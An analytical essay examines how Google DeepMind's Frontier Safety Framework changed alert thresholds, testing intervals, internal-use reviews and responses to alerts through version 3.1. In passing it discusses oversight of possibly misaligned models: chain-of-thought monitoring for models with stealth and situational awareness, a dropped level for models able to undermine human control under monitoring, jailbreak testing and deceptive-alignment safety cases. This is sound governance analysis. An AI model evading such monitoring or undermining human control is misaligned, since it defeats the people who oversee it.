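Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has been able to run early warning evaluations more often or adjust the alert threshold if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This replaced the fixed schedule as the main protection against fast progress. It is more flexible because the company can respond at once if scores rise faster than expected.

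The Framework permits this adjustment but does not require it. Google DeepMind did not specify in version 2.0 how it would measure the rate of progress or what rate would make the buffer inadequate, and later versions are no more precise. Because the company learns how fast its models are improving mainly by testing them, it may discover that the buffer was too small only after a model has used it up.

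### What Google DeepMind has published

The sixfold rise and the three months in version 1.0 are the only figures for the size of the buffer in any version of the Framework, and neither is a test score. In its reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the company published many scores and stated which models had reached an alert threshold, but it did not give the value of any threshold, so readers can only narrow the values down from the results.

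| Domain | Main evidence | What the reports reveal about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hard "key skills" challenges | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it with 6 of 12 solved, and Gemini 3 Pro with 11 of 12 |
| AI research | Average score on RE-Bench | It is above human performance, and Gemini 3 Pro is "substantially below" it |
| CBRN | Expert reading of several kinds of test | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold in use under version 3.0 |
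| Harmful manipulation | Study of changes in people's beliefs and behaviour | Gemini 3 Pro did not come near it |

If the cyber alert threshold depended only on the number of hard challenges solved, it was six or lower in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell the exact number. A threshold of six would mean the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was prompt, while an earlier model might have come close to a threshold of three. Outsiders also could not tell if the company changed the threshold.

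### Judgement or a fixed trigger

Critics of company safety policies had asked for more precise thresholds before Google DeepMind moved to less precise ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collected objections that capability thresholds were too loosely defined to trigger safeguards reliably and too vague for outsiders to verify. He cited British government guidance recommending "specific, testable observations", on which different observers with the same information would agree. The criticism concerned danger levels such as the CCLs, but it applies at least as strongly to an alert threshold that rests on unspecified expert opinion.

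Zvi sees the same trend towards overall judgement at all the leading laboratories. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture but fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He considers the laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". He also often could not tell what the scores in the Gemini 4 Argon report meant. Outside experts could check Google DeepMind's judgement, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company has not specified when it would involve them or what it would tell them.

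Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Its own test results support this explanation. By Gemini 2.5, models solved nearly all of the easy and medium capture-the-flag exercises and almost none of the hard ones, so none of the three sets could distinguish the new models from the previous generation. The key skills benchmark then went from half solved to almost fully solved in one generation.

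High scores have also been poor evidence of real danger. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the company's 12 older challenges but completed none of its 13 harder ones, each of which simulates a full attack with several stages. A rule that treated 11 out of 12 as the danger level would have been wrong, and a rule tied to the older test would soon have stopped being informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging.

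Pistillo proposes replacing broad capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", smaller components that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Standards bodies would define a common list. This would let outsiders compare companies and could give earlier warnings, since a model should acquire some of the components before it has them all. The key skills benchmark already partly follows this approach, but it also shows the approach's limits, because a model can master most of the separate skills and still fail to combine them into an attack.

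The case for expert judgement is strongest when the company decides whether a model has reached a CCL, because misreading one test could block a harmless model or release a dangerous one. The case is weaker for the alert, which only leads the company to look more closely. A fixed score could always trigger the alert, and experts could raise one earlier but not cancel it.

The need to replace tests also doesn't explain why the thresholds are secret. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of companies' published documents, rates documentation as weaker when it gives readers a polished conclusion without the decision rule or elicitation conditions behind it. Google DeepMind published much of the information about elicitation conditions in its Gemini 3 Pro report, including attempts and tools. It could also publish the decision rules, with little downside, for tests that are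 now too easy for its models, starting with the score on the 12 hard challenges that set off the cyber alert.

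## When models are tested since 2025

Google DeepMind dropped its fixed testing intervals in February 2025. Since then, it has scheduled full rounds of tests mainly around a model's first release and any large gain in capability after that.

### From "regularly" to the first release

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind intended to evaluate its most powerful frontier models "regularly". It also intended to evaluate any of them that could show an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models and, where appropriate, to estimate the risks before and during training.

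An outsider cannot tell from either rule when the next test is due. A company could test every month or every year and still be testing regularly. The rule on exceptional increases is also partly circular, because the company needs some sign of an increase before it runs the tests that would best measure one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies cover evaluation frequency. The list does not record how long each developer may go between tests.

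Version 2.0 did not tie testing to release either. If a model reached a CCL, a governance body had to approve a safety case before "general availability", which the company defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental release could fall outside that definition.

Google DeepMind closed this gap in version 3.0, seven months later. It would carry out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of every new frontier model, and for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. To find such gains, it would test candidate versions on general capabilities such as coding and reasoning, as well as on behaviour and efficiency, for example at the end of a pre-training or post-training run.

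The duty to reassess later versions of a model ended when the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one. This saved effort on superseded models, but it assumed that the newer model was more capable in every dangerous domain. An update to an older model could still make it better at hacking than the newer one. Version 3.1 of the framework no longer contains this end point.

### How version 3.1 decides whether to test again

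The testing requirements depend on whether Google DeepMind regards a model as new or as a new version of an existing one. Under version 3.1 of the framework, two versions count as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new frontier model needs a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before its first external deployment. A later version needs one only if it meets two conditions.

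The process for a later version starts when a post-training run ends. The company then assesses various checkpoints for material capability change. It considers where each checkpoint comes from, its size, its modality (text, images or sound) and its scores on general benchmarks. This takes little extra work, since developers already know the first three and run general benchmarks anyway.

The company compares the checkpoint with the last one that went through a full assessment, which may be several versions back. This is a good baseline because if the company compared each version only with the one just before, a model could improve a little at a time and never show a material change.

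The new version gets a full assessment only if it meets two conditions. It must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and the company must believe the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To judge the second condition, the company may run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below every CCL and TCL.

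The second condition is new. In version 3.0, a material gain was enough to require another assessment, and its possible effect on the company's reasons for accepting the risk was given only as the explanation. Now that this effect is a separate condition, Google DeepMind can decide that a model has become materially better but doesn't need a full assessment. That is reasonable for a model that has improved only at translation, but riskier for one that has improved at programming, because the company has to judge how much the gain helps an attacker before running the tests designed to find out.

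The lighter tests can also miss a model that crosses an alert threshold. Their stated purpose is to confirm that a model remains below the CCLs and TCLs, but the alert thresholds are lower and are part of the full assessment. Suppose a new version passes the alert threshold for cyberattacks but stays below the CCL. The lighter tests correctly find it below the CCL, the company concludes that the risk is still acceptable, and no full assessment or alert follows. Google DeepMind could prevent this by also comparing the lighter tests' results with the alert threshold, but version 3.1 does not require that.

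For models that are not on the frontier, the company "may" use the same change assessment to see whether they need a full assessment. This matters for Google's smaller, cheaper Flash models, which it updates often.

### The exemption for low-risk releases

A footnote in version 3.1 contains an exception to the rule on first releases. The company may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The glossary describes such deployments as small, private releases restricted to particular groups or organisations.

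The exemption applies only if the responsible governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. For a CCL, this includes a safety case. In effect, the company can assume the worst about the model's capabilities instead of measuring them. For example, if 20 vetted researchers use a model under close monitoring, the company may be able to show that little could go wrong however capable the model is.

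The argument depends on who has access, so it no longer holds when access widens. The exemption also postpones the alert. If the company skips the assessment for trusted testers, it may not learn that a model is near a CCL until it prepares the wider release, when commercial plans are already under way. Google DeepMind does not limit the number of testers or how long such a release may last.

### One model under both rules

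An invented example shows how the 2024 and 2026 rules differ. A company releases a new model on 1 March and three later versions on 1 May, 1 August and 1 November. It fine-tunes the model continuously, and effective compute grows too slowly for the sixfold rule to matter. Under either rule, the company completes a full round of tests just before 1 March.

The general benchmark score is a proxy for overall capability, and the company treats a gain of 8 points as material. Google DeepMind has not published such a figure.

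| Release (invented) | General score | 2024 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 1 March | 60 | Full round just completed | Full assessment before release |
| Version 2, 1 May | 62 | No new round yet; the next is due on 1 June | Gain of 2 points, no full assessment |
| Version 3, 1 August | 66 | Last round was on 1 June | Gain of 6 points, no full assessment |
| Version 4, 1 November | 70 | Last round was on 1 September | Gain of 10 points, full assessment before release if the second condition is also met |

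By 1 November the company has run three full rounds under the 2024 rule and two, eight months apart, under the 2026 rule. The choice of baseline matters for version 4, which is only 4 points better than version 3 but 10 points better than the last version to have a full assessment.

The 2026 rule works better if a large gain comes early. If version 2 scores 72 instead of 62, the company has to consider a full assessment before it releases the model on 1 May. Under the 2024 rule, it could release version 2 on schedule and test it on 1 June, after customers had used it for a month.

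The 2024 rule can reveal a narrow gain sooner. Suppose version 3 still scores 66 on general benchmarks but has become much better at hacking and crossed the cyber alert threshold. Under the 2024 rule, the company finds this in its 1 September round, a month after release. Under the 2026 rule, the general score gives no reason for a full assessment, and the lighter hacking tests are optional. If the company doesn't run them, or checks only that the model is below the CCL, the alert comes just before version 4, nearly three months after version 3 was released.

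### What the company gained and lost

Testing by event directs effort to the models that need it. A fixed schedule can require a full round of tests for a model that has hardly changed, and frequent deadlines made Anthropic's tests less thorough. Testing by event also works better when new models arrive quickly. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, four weeks after Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Testing every three months could have missed Carbon entirely, whereas testing by event would require a full assessment of it, as a new frontier model, before any general release.

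Whether Carbon counts as a new model depends on whether it shares a foundational training run with Argon. Google calls Carbon "our next frontier model" in its announcement, but that label alone doesn't show whether they share one. If they do, the rule for later versions applies, and the company has to judge whether Carbon's gains over Argon are material.

Testing by event could give a more exact safety buffer than testing by calendar. In the example, no version can gain 8 points or more without the company considering a full assessment. If danger rose in step with the general score, and every material gain led to a full assessment, an alert threshold 8 points below the CCL would be low enough. A model that passed one assessment without an alert could not reach the CCL before the next, however fast it improved. But this requires the company to decide what counts as material and stick to it.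 Version 3.1 doesn't define "material" with a number, so the size of the buffer can't be calculated.

There is also no maximum time between full assessments. A model can stay in use indefinitely without another one if none of its later versions shows a material gain. A new round would mostly repeat old results if the model's capabilities had not changed, but a check that starts at the end of a post-training run misses improvements made without training, such as better scaffolding. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate such improvements in the full assessment and monitors models after release. The three-month rule, read broadly, would have required another round anyway.

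The full assessment of a new frontier model can wait until just before release, and nothing limits how far the model may be ahead of its predecessor. A new model could therefore be above the CCL when its predecessor was below the alert threshold. The company would still learn of the danger before release, which protects the public, but it would have had no time to prepare. Tests during training would give it more time. Under version 3.1 the company conducts its risk management process on various checkpoints throughout development "as appropriate", with no fixed schedule.

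### Use inside Google before release

Google's own staff may use a model long before outsiders do. In the invented example, suppose they start on 1 January. Under the 2026 rule, the full assessment can wait until just before the release on 1 March, so staff may use the model for two months without one. Under the 2024 rule, a sixfold rise in effective compute made new tests due whether or not Google planned to release the model.

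Criminal attacks are much less of a concern with internal use than with public release. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders at the current danger levels. Internal use matters more for risks from AI research and misaligned models, because a laboratory may be where such a model can do the most. Google DeepMind therefore requires a review before "high-risk internal deployments" of a model that has reached a CCL or TCL in these domains. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

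The review applies to models that have reached a danger level, but the only fixed date for checking whether a model has reached one is its first external release. For a model at the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, the company also promises periodic assessments of the remaining misalignment risk, including risk from internal use. It does not say how often it will do these assessments, and the promise takes effect only once the company knows that the model is at that level.

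Internal use is already extensive. On the day Google introduced Argon to its first outside users, The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google engineers had been using the model for daily work, including debugging, large code migrations and algorithm design. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google was giving its internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Neither report indicates that staff used an untested model, but both show why a testing schedule tied to external release can miss an important part of a model's use.

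### No stated reason for dropping the numbers

Google DeepMind has not publicly explained why it removed the two intervals. Its announcement of version 2.0, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), describes the main changes as stronger security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for safeguards and a new approach to deceptive alignment. It does not mention the testing schedule.

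The omission stands out because the company did explain smaller changes. In footnotes to version 2.0, it gave its reasons for dropping autonomy as a separate domain and for revising the levels of deployment safeguards. The announcement of version 3.0 refers to lessons from using earlier versions but does not connect them to test intervals. The list of changes in version 3.1 mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

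Version 3.0's reason for reassessing a model after a material gain supports adding event-based tests, but the company could have kept a maximum interval alongside them. It probably dropped the numbers for practical reasons. The difficulties with effective compute were a good reason to drop the sixfold rule, but they do not apply to the three-month interval, which requires only tracking dates.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

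The looser rules had their first public test within two months, when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Google promoted it as its most capable model but published no safety report with it. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

In reply, a Google product leader told TechCrunch that the company considered the model experimental, had already tested its safety, and would publish a model card (a short document on a model's design, testing and limits) when the model became generally available. This was consistent with version 2.0, which also placed its strictest check before general availability. But a publicly available experimental model exposes people to the same capabilities as a finished one.

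Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after launch. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager". A spokesperson had told Fortune that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family", and Bankston feared this meant Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can make a model behave very differently from the original.

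His objection also applies to the later rules. Since version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind has committed to retesting model versions that become materially more capable. If it reports only once per model family, outsiders cannot tell whether a given version was fully assessed or, if it wasn't, why the company decided that it didn't need to be.

In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the safety commitments that it and other companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

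Google may have finished every relevant test before the March launch, as it suggested, even though publication came late. But the Framework then set no fixed interval for testing and did not require tests before an experimental release, so outsiders had no deadline against which to check the claim. Three weeks after the letter, version 3.0 made the first external deployment the trigger for testing, though Google has not linked this change to the letter.

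### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of the framework and ran its full tests on an earlier version of the model. Some difference between the tested and released versions is hard to avoid, because a full assessment takes time and developers often continue post-training until shortly before a launch. The assessment therefore covers the released model only if the company also shows that the last changes made little difference. The material capability change assessment, which Google DeepMind named and described in more detail five months later, is meant to check this.

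The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed in February 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, its safety evaluation results were consistent with the original assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison covers the safety and tone of the model's answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. These measures can stay the same while a model becomes much better at hacking, so they provide little information about how close it is to a CCL.

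Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the date of each card's latest update, gives an idea of how many decisions the new rule requires. The cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash date from 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, or four versions in about 15 weeks. A three-month interval would have called for one or two rounds of tests in that time. The 2026 rule could have led to anywhere from none to four, depending on how the company classified each model and judged its gains.

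Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, first to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express reports that Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access before release, and was still adjusting the model's safeguards with feedback from early testers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, describes the company's approach to the model's safety. The model card has the same date, and the full safety report also appeared that month. Google released the model more widely to developers, businesses and subscribers at about the same time.

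The detailed public evidence came with the wider release, about two weeks after the first outsiders got the model. This was a clear improvement on how Gemini 2.5 Pro was handled. Zvi says the report is 217 pages long, and quotes the company as saying it expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly.

The dates do not show whether the company ran the full assessment before 30 September, as the basic rule requires, or relied on the exemption. A private release to selected defenders resembles the small deployments that the footnote describes, but calling it low-risk would have taken a strong argument, because Hindustan Times reports that trusted defenders were to receive Argon without cyber guardrails. The safety of that arrangement would depend almost entirely on who the users were and how well Google and its partners controlled access.

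Google released Carbon in the same two stages. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reported on 28 October that only selected cybersecurity companies had access at first. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November. A version of the model card list with an entry from 5 November has no card for Carbon, so Google had apparently not published one in the first week of limited access.

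### What the law requires on timing

Two sets of legal rules now affect when Google must assess its models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Google has signed the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which describes one way to comply.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory completes a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It also runs lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout the model's life. It may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things. Google could therefore have kept intervals like those of 2024 as triggers for lighter tests.

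A signatory must also repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Google DeepMind has used very similar language since version 3.0, so the Code probably shaped its event-based rule. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise finds that the latest framework makes it easier to see how Google carries out its regulatory obligations, including when it reassesses new model versions. But the Code cannot fully explain why the company dropped the numbers, because the final text appeared five months after version 2.0.

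The Code also sets a maximum interval between full assessments, which the Framework does not. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the EU market. Exceptions apply, for example, if the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. Unless an exception applied, the eight-month gap in the invented example would be too long for a leading model that had changed in the meantime.

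California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure and does not set a testing interval. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the law requires Google to follow the timing rules it sets for itself. A large developer must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Its framework must describe how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

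SB 53 also covers internal use. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require new capability tests for each summary, but the office regularly receives information about models that the public may not yet have seen.

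## What happens after an alert

After an alert, Google DeepMind must examine the model more closely, with expert help as needed, and draw up a response plan, but version 3.1 sets no deadline for either step. According to the glossary, the plan is meant to prepare for future models reaching the CCL, so it concerns the next model as much as the one that triggered the alert. The glossary also ties response plans to a "new" alert threshold, so it is unclear whether the company must write another plan if a successor model is above the same threshold or can keep the old one.

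The remaining steps are a residual risk assessment (an estimate of the risk left after mitigations) and a decision by a governance body. They apply only to models that have reached a TCL or CCL, not to those that have merely set off an alert. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that corporate governance bodies would review and approve the plan for responding to an alert, and it named three candidates: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Since version 3.0, the Framework has neither named the councils nor required anyone to approve the plan, though senior staff may still approve it in practice.

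Version 3.1 also lets the company wait until a model reaches a TCL or CCL before choosing specific mitigations, because it cannot always predict which will be appropriate. Waiting is sensible for some safeguards, such as a filter for dangerous requests, which works better if its designers know what the finished model can do and how attackers currently operate. But an insider-risk team takes months to build, so a useful response plan would start such slow work immediately and leave only the quick decisions for later.

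### Three possible findings

After the closer look, the company may find that the model has reached the CCL, that it has not, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

Version 2.0 defined the cyber uplift CCL by a tenfold cost reduction. Suppose testers estimate how much cheaper a model makes a major attack and give a plausible range around each estimate. A model with a range of two to seven times is below the CCL, and one with a range of 11 to 20 times has reached it. If the range is four to 12 times, the best estimate is below ten, but the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the CCL.

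In this last case, Google DeepMind uses its "cannot rule out" designation and promises to "mitigate accordingly". The designation does not appear in the Framework, whose acceptance rules cover only models that have reached a level and models that have not.

| Finding for a misuse CCL | Safety case | Security of the weights | Release outside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Not needed | No level recommended | Acceptable, unless the model has reached a TCL |
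| Cannot be ruled out | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified beyond "mitigate accordingly" |
| Reached | Needed | Security Level 2+, or another level that the company judges adequate | Only after a governance body accepts the remaining risk |

The safest reading of the middle row is that the company should treat the model as if it had reached the CCL. Google DeepMind accepts models below every CCL because they should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. It cannot make that argument about a model that might have those capabilities. But "accordingly" could also mean lighter, precautionary safeguards, and outsiders can't point to any text that commits the company to either reading.

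The designation can be temporary. The company at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL, but later analysis found that it had not. In the hypothetical cyber case, further tests might narrow the range from 4–12 times to 5–8 times. Because uncertainty can lead to the designation, the company has a reason to test more thoroughly.

Uncertainty in the estimate can also eliminate the warning time. Suppose the alert threshold is a fivefold cost reduction and the true value could be twice the estimate. A model estimated at fivefold then triggers the alert and receives the "cannot rule out" designation on the same day, so the company needs safeguards immediately. To have time to prepare, it would have to set the alert threshold well below fivefold.

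A model found to be below the CCL can still be released with mitigations. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company continues to apply mitigations before models reach the thresholds, and Google DeepMind kept its cyber mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro, which was above the alert threshold but below the CCL. These safeguards are precautionary, and the Framework does not set a standard that they have to meet.

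### What the company must show once a model reaches a CCL

For a misuse CCL, the company first develops safeguards and tests how well they work. Red teams try to get around them, automated tests measure how often the model refuses, and threat modelling estimates the consequences of a failure. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has separate sections on the coverage of its misuse safeguards and on their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

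The residual risk assessment may then include other factors, such as how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse comparable models, and whether the model could become more capable after the assessment. A safety case supplements the assessment. The governance body reviews both before any external deployment, and it sees material updates to the safety case after release.

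In version 3.0, the assessment of the safeguards was a safety case. The safety case now supplements a broader assessment, which is also required for models at a TCL. This change extends the basic process to more models but makes it less clear how much the final decision depends on the safety case.

Version 1.0 proposed a more exact test for such a decision. At its second level of deployment safeguards, Google DeepMind planned to set a target of keeping incidents below a number specified in advance, and to release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met the target. The company later based its safety-case process on this level and extended it to every CCL, but dropped the target. Since version 2.0, the test has been whether the safety case is "adequate" or the risk "acceptable".

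Safety cases are still new to AI, and a weak one gives little reassurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares safety cases from AI alignment research with established practice in safety assurance, the field where safety cases originated, and finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have adapted the method. Its worked example covers deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities, which are among the harder cases for a developer to argue.

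Security is a separate condition. The framework recommends Security Level 2+ for all three misuse CCLs. For models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, it recommends Level 3, which may add measures to prevent anyone from accessing the weights on their own. For models that can fully automate a research team's work, it recommends Level 4, which may include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

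These are recommendations because Google DeepMind can satisfy the condition in two other ways. It can judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

For models at a machine-learning research CCL, the review before high-risk internal deployments also includes a safety case. Version 3.0 instead required a safety case for "large scale" internal deployments. The change makes sense because a model that a small team uses to build security infrastructure could do more damage than a writing assistant for the entire staff. But someone now has to judge a deployment's risk before the review starts, which is harder than checking its size.

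### Whether an alert can stop a model

The Framework's wording on pausing deployment or development has weakened since 2024. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the alert stage before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The purpose was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, or was deployed at a CCL without appropriate deployment safeguards.

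In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the response plan "may involve" a hold if readily available mitigations were not sufficient. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold, and the announcement of version 3.0 by Flynn and colleagues does not mention the removal.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready after an alert | If the model is still distant from the CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The company would hold deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests | No separate rule |
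| 2.0 | The plan may involve a hold until adequate mitigations are available | The plan may add further capability assessments |
| 3.0 | No mention of a hold | The plan may add further capability assessments |
| 3.1 | No mention of a hold | The plan may include updating the alert threshold, if the risk remains acceptable |

Version 3.1 retains a set of conditions for models that have reached a danger level. Google DeepMind may not release such a model externally until the governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike the rule in version 2.0, this also covers experimental releases. In version 3.0, the company introduced its conditions for accepting a model with the words "if, for example", which left room for other grounds. Version 3.1 is tighter because the company deleted "for example".

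Further development only has to meet the security condition, because deployment safeguards do not have to be ready for it. If Google DeepMind judged the security of a model at a CCL to be inadequate, continuing to develop it would not be acceptable under the Framework. This implies that development would have to stop, though the company does not say so explicitly.

The larger change is in when a stop could take effect. Suppose an alert comes on 1 March, the necessary security upgrade will take six months, and the next model will reach the CCL on 1 June. Under version 1.0, the company would have had to put development on hold or find another way to keep the model below the CCL until 1 September. Under version 3.1, it can continue training until 1 June without any special measures. The security condition applies from that day, but by then the weights exist. Even if the company stopped training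 at once, someone could steal them before the upgrade is finished on 1 September.

The older wording deserves only limited credit. Version 1.0 allowed additional tests instead of a hold, and tests alone do not protect a model. Google DeepMind also replaced Version 1.0 at about the time it had planned to have it in place, so that version's firmest language may never have governed a fully working process. Saying that a plan "may involve" a hold was hardly a commitment, since a company can always choose to pause.

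In the earlier versions, Google DeepMind acknowledged that an alert could come before safeguards were ready, and named a remedy. METR counts the company among eight developers whose safety policies include conditions for halting development plans. That description clearly fits versions 1.0 and 2.0, but it fits version 3.1 only if the security condition counts as a condition for halting development.

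### Answering an alert by changing the tests

A company can also respond to an alert by improving its measurements. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model was still "quite distant" from a CCL, the response plan could add capability assessments to show when the company needed stronger safeguards. The original alert threshold could stay in place, with a second, more precise test above it.

In Version 3.1, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate", if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. The company could raise or lower the threshold, but raising it is the obvious change when the model that triggered the alert turns out to be far from the CCL.

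If a model passes the test but experts find that it is nowhere near the CCL, the test was too easy or the threshold too low, and there is a good case for making the test harder or raising the threshold. Otherwise, every later model will set off the same alert, and staff will learn to ignore it. The change also frees experts to work on domains where the danger is closer.

The objection is that the company can move the alert threshold each time a model reaches it. In a hypothetical example with two alerts, a company uses a test with 60 challenges and expects models to improve by at most ten challenges between assessments. It believes that a model reaches the CCL at 30 solved challenges, so it sets the alert threshold at 20.

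1. The first model solves 22 and sets off the alert. Experts find that it cannot combine its skills into a full attack. They conclude that the CCL is really at about 40, and the company raises the threshold to 30.
2. The next model solves 31 and sets off the alert again. The experts find that it still needs too much human help. They now place the CCL at about 50, and the company raises the threshold to 40.

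A third model then solves 39 challenges and sets off no alert. If the latest estimate is right, the model is 11 challenges below the CCL and both changes were useful corrections. If the original estimate was right, the second model had already passed the CCL, and the third is nine challenges above it. The safety buffer was ten challenges throughout, so the company could say at every step that the buffer remained appropriate.

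Both accounts fit the same three results, so the company cannot tell from the test scores which is true. It needs separate evidence about where the danger begins, such as a trial of how much the model helps people with a relevant task. The case for a higher threshold would be even more convincing if the company decided what evidence would justify one before testing a model. Otherwise, each new reason to doubt the alert may appear only after a model has set it off.

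Version 3.1 gives some protection by requiring the company to find both that the risk is acceptable and that the model is distant from the CCL. But it does not define "distant", require outside experts to agree, or commit the company to publishing the change. The option is also hard to reconcile with the glossary, which places alert thresholds only "marginally" before the CCLs. A model at such a threshold could hardly be distant from the CCL, so the option makes sense only if the company has misplaced the threshold or set it more cautiously than the glossary suggests.

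Thresholds can also change because the company redefines the danger level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the CBRN alert, but Gemini 3 Pro did not under version 3.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Such a revision may be correct, but for outsiders it has the same effect as raising the threshold, because the alert disappears even though the models are no less capable.

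Adding a test while keeping the old threshold, as versions 2.0 and 3.0 allowed, avoids much of this problem. The old alert still records which models passed it, and the new test determines when stronger safeguards are due. However, alerts that are no longer very informative accumulate. A company could limit this buildup by retiring an old threshold, but only after later evidence had confirmed that its alert was a false alarm.

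### How tracked levels bring safeguards forward

TCLs partly make up for the alert's reduced role. When a model reaches one, the company must assess the residual risk, and the governance body must accept that risk before external deployment. Reaching an alert threshold triggers neither requirement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the TCLs for starting this process before the risk becomes severe.

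A model at a TCL faces lighter requirements than one at a CCL. It does not need a safety case, and Google DeepMind recommends no particular security level for it, so the company judges for itself whether the weights are adequately protected.

In the CBRN domain, a model should normally reach the TCL for significant harm before the CCL for severe harm, so the company would already have tested safeguards when a more capable model arrived. But the GovAI reviewer points out that the two definitions differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain the difference in practice. If the company cannot tell the two levels apart in testing, the lower one provides little extra time.

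The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL also triggers safeguards for use inside Google. If Google DeepMind finds the residual risk from internal deployment unacceptable, it will add measures such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Google DeepMind can also accept a model at this TCL if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make misalignment dangerous. The decision therefore depends on evidence about the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

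This is firmer than the approach in version 3.0. That version had a CCL with almost the same definition, but Google DeepMind called the level illustrative and attached no acceptance criteria to it. Version 3.0 also had a second level for models that could undermine human control even under monitoring, and the company was still researching safeguards for it. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to that level, so the Framework no longer marks the point at which monitoring stops being enough.

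Alert thresholds exist only for CCLs. Early warning evaluations also measure how close a model is to a TCL, but no set point below a TCL requires Google DeepMind to prepare safeguards. The company may therefore learn that it needs safeguards only when it finds that a model has reached the TCL. It can delay a large public release until the safeguards are ready, but delay helps less when staff are already using the model.

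Cyber risk and harmful manipulation have no TCLs. In those domains, the Framework still requires no residual risk assessment between the alert and the CCL.

### The allowance for rival models

When Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk of a misuse TCL or CCL, it may consider the models other companies already offer. If another publicly available model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model is less likely to add much risk. This can help justify a release, but it is only one of several factors. The company does not list this factor for machine-learning research or misalignment.

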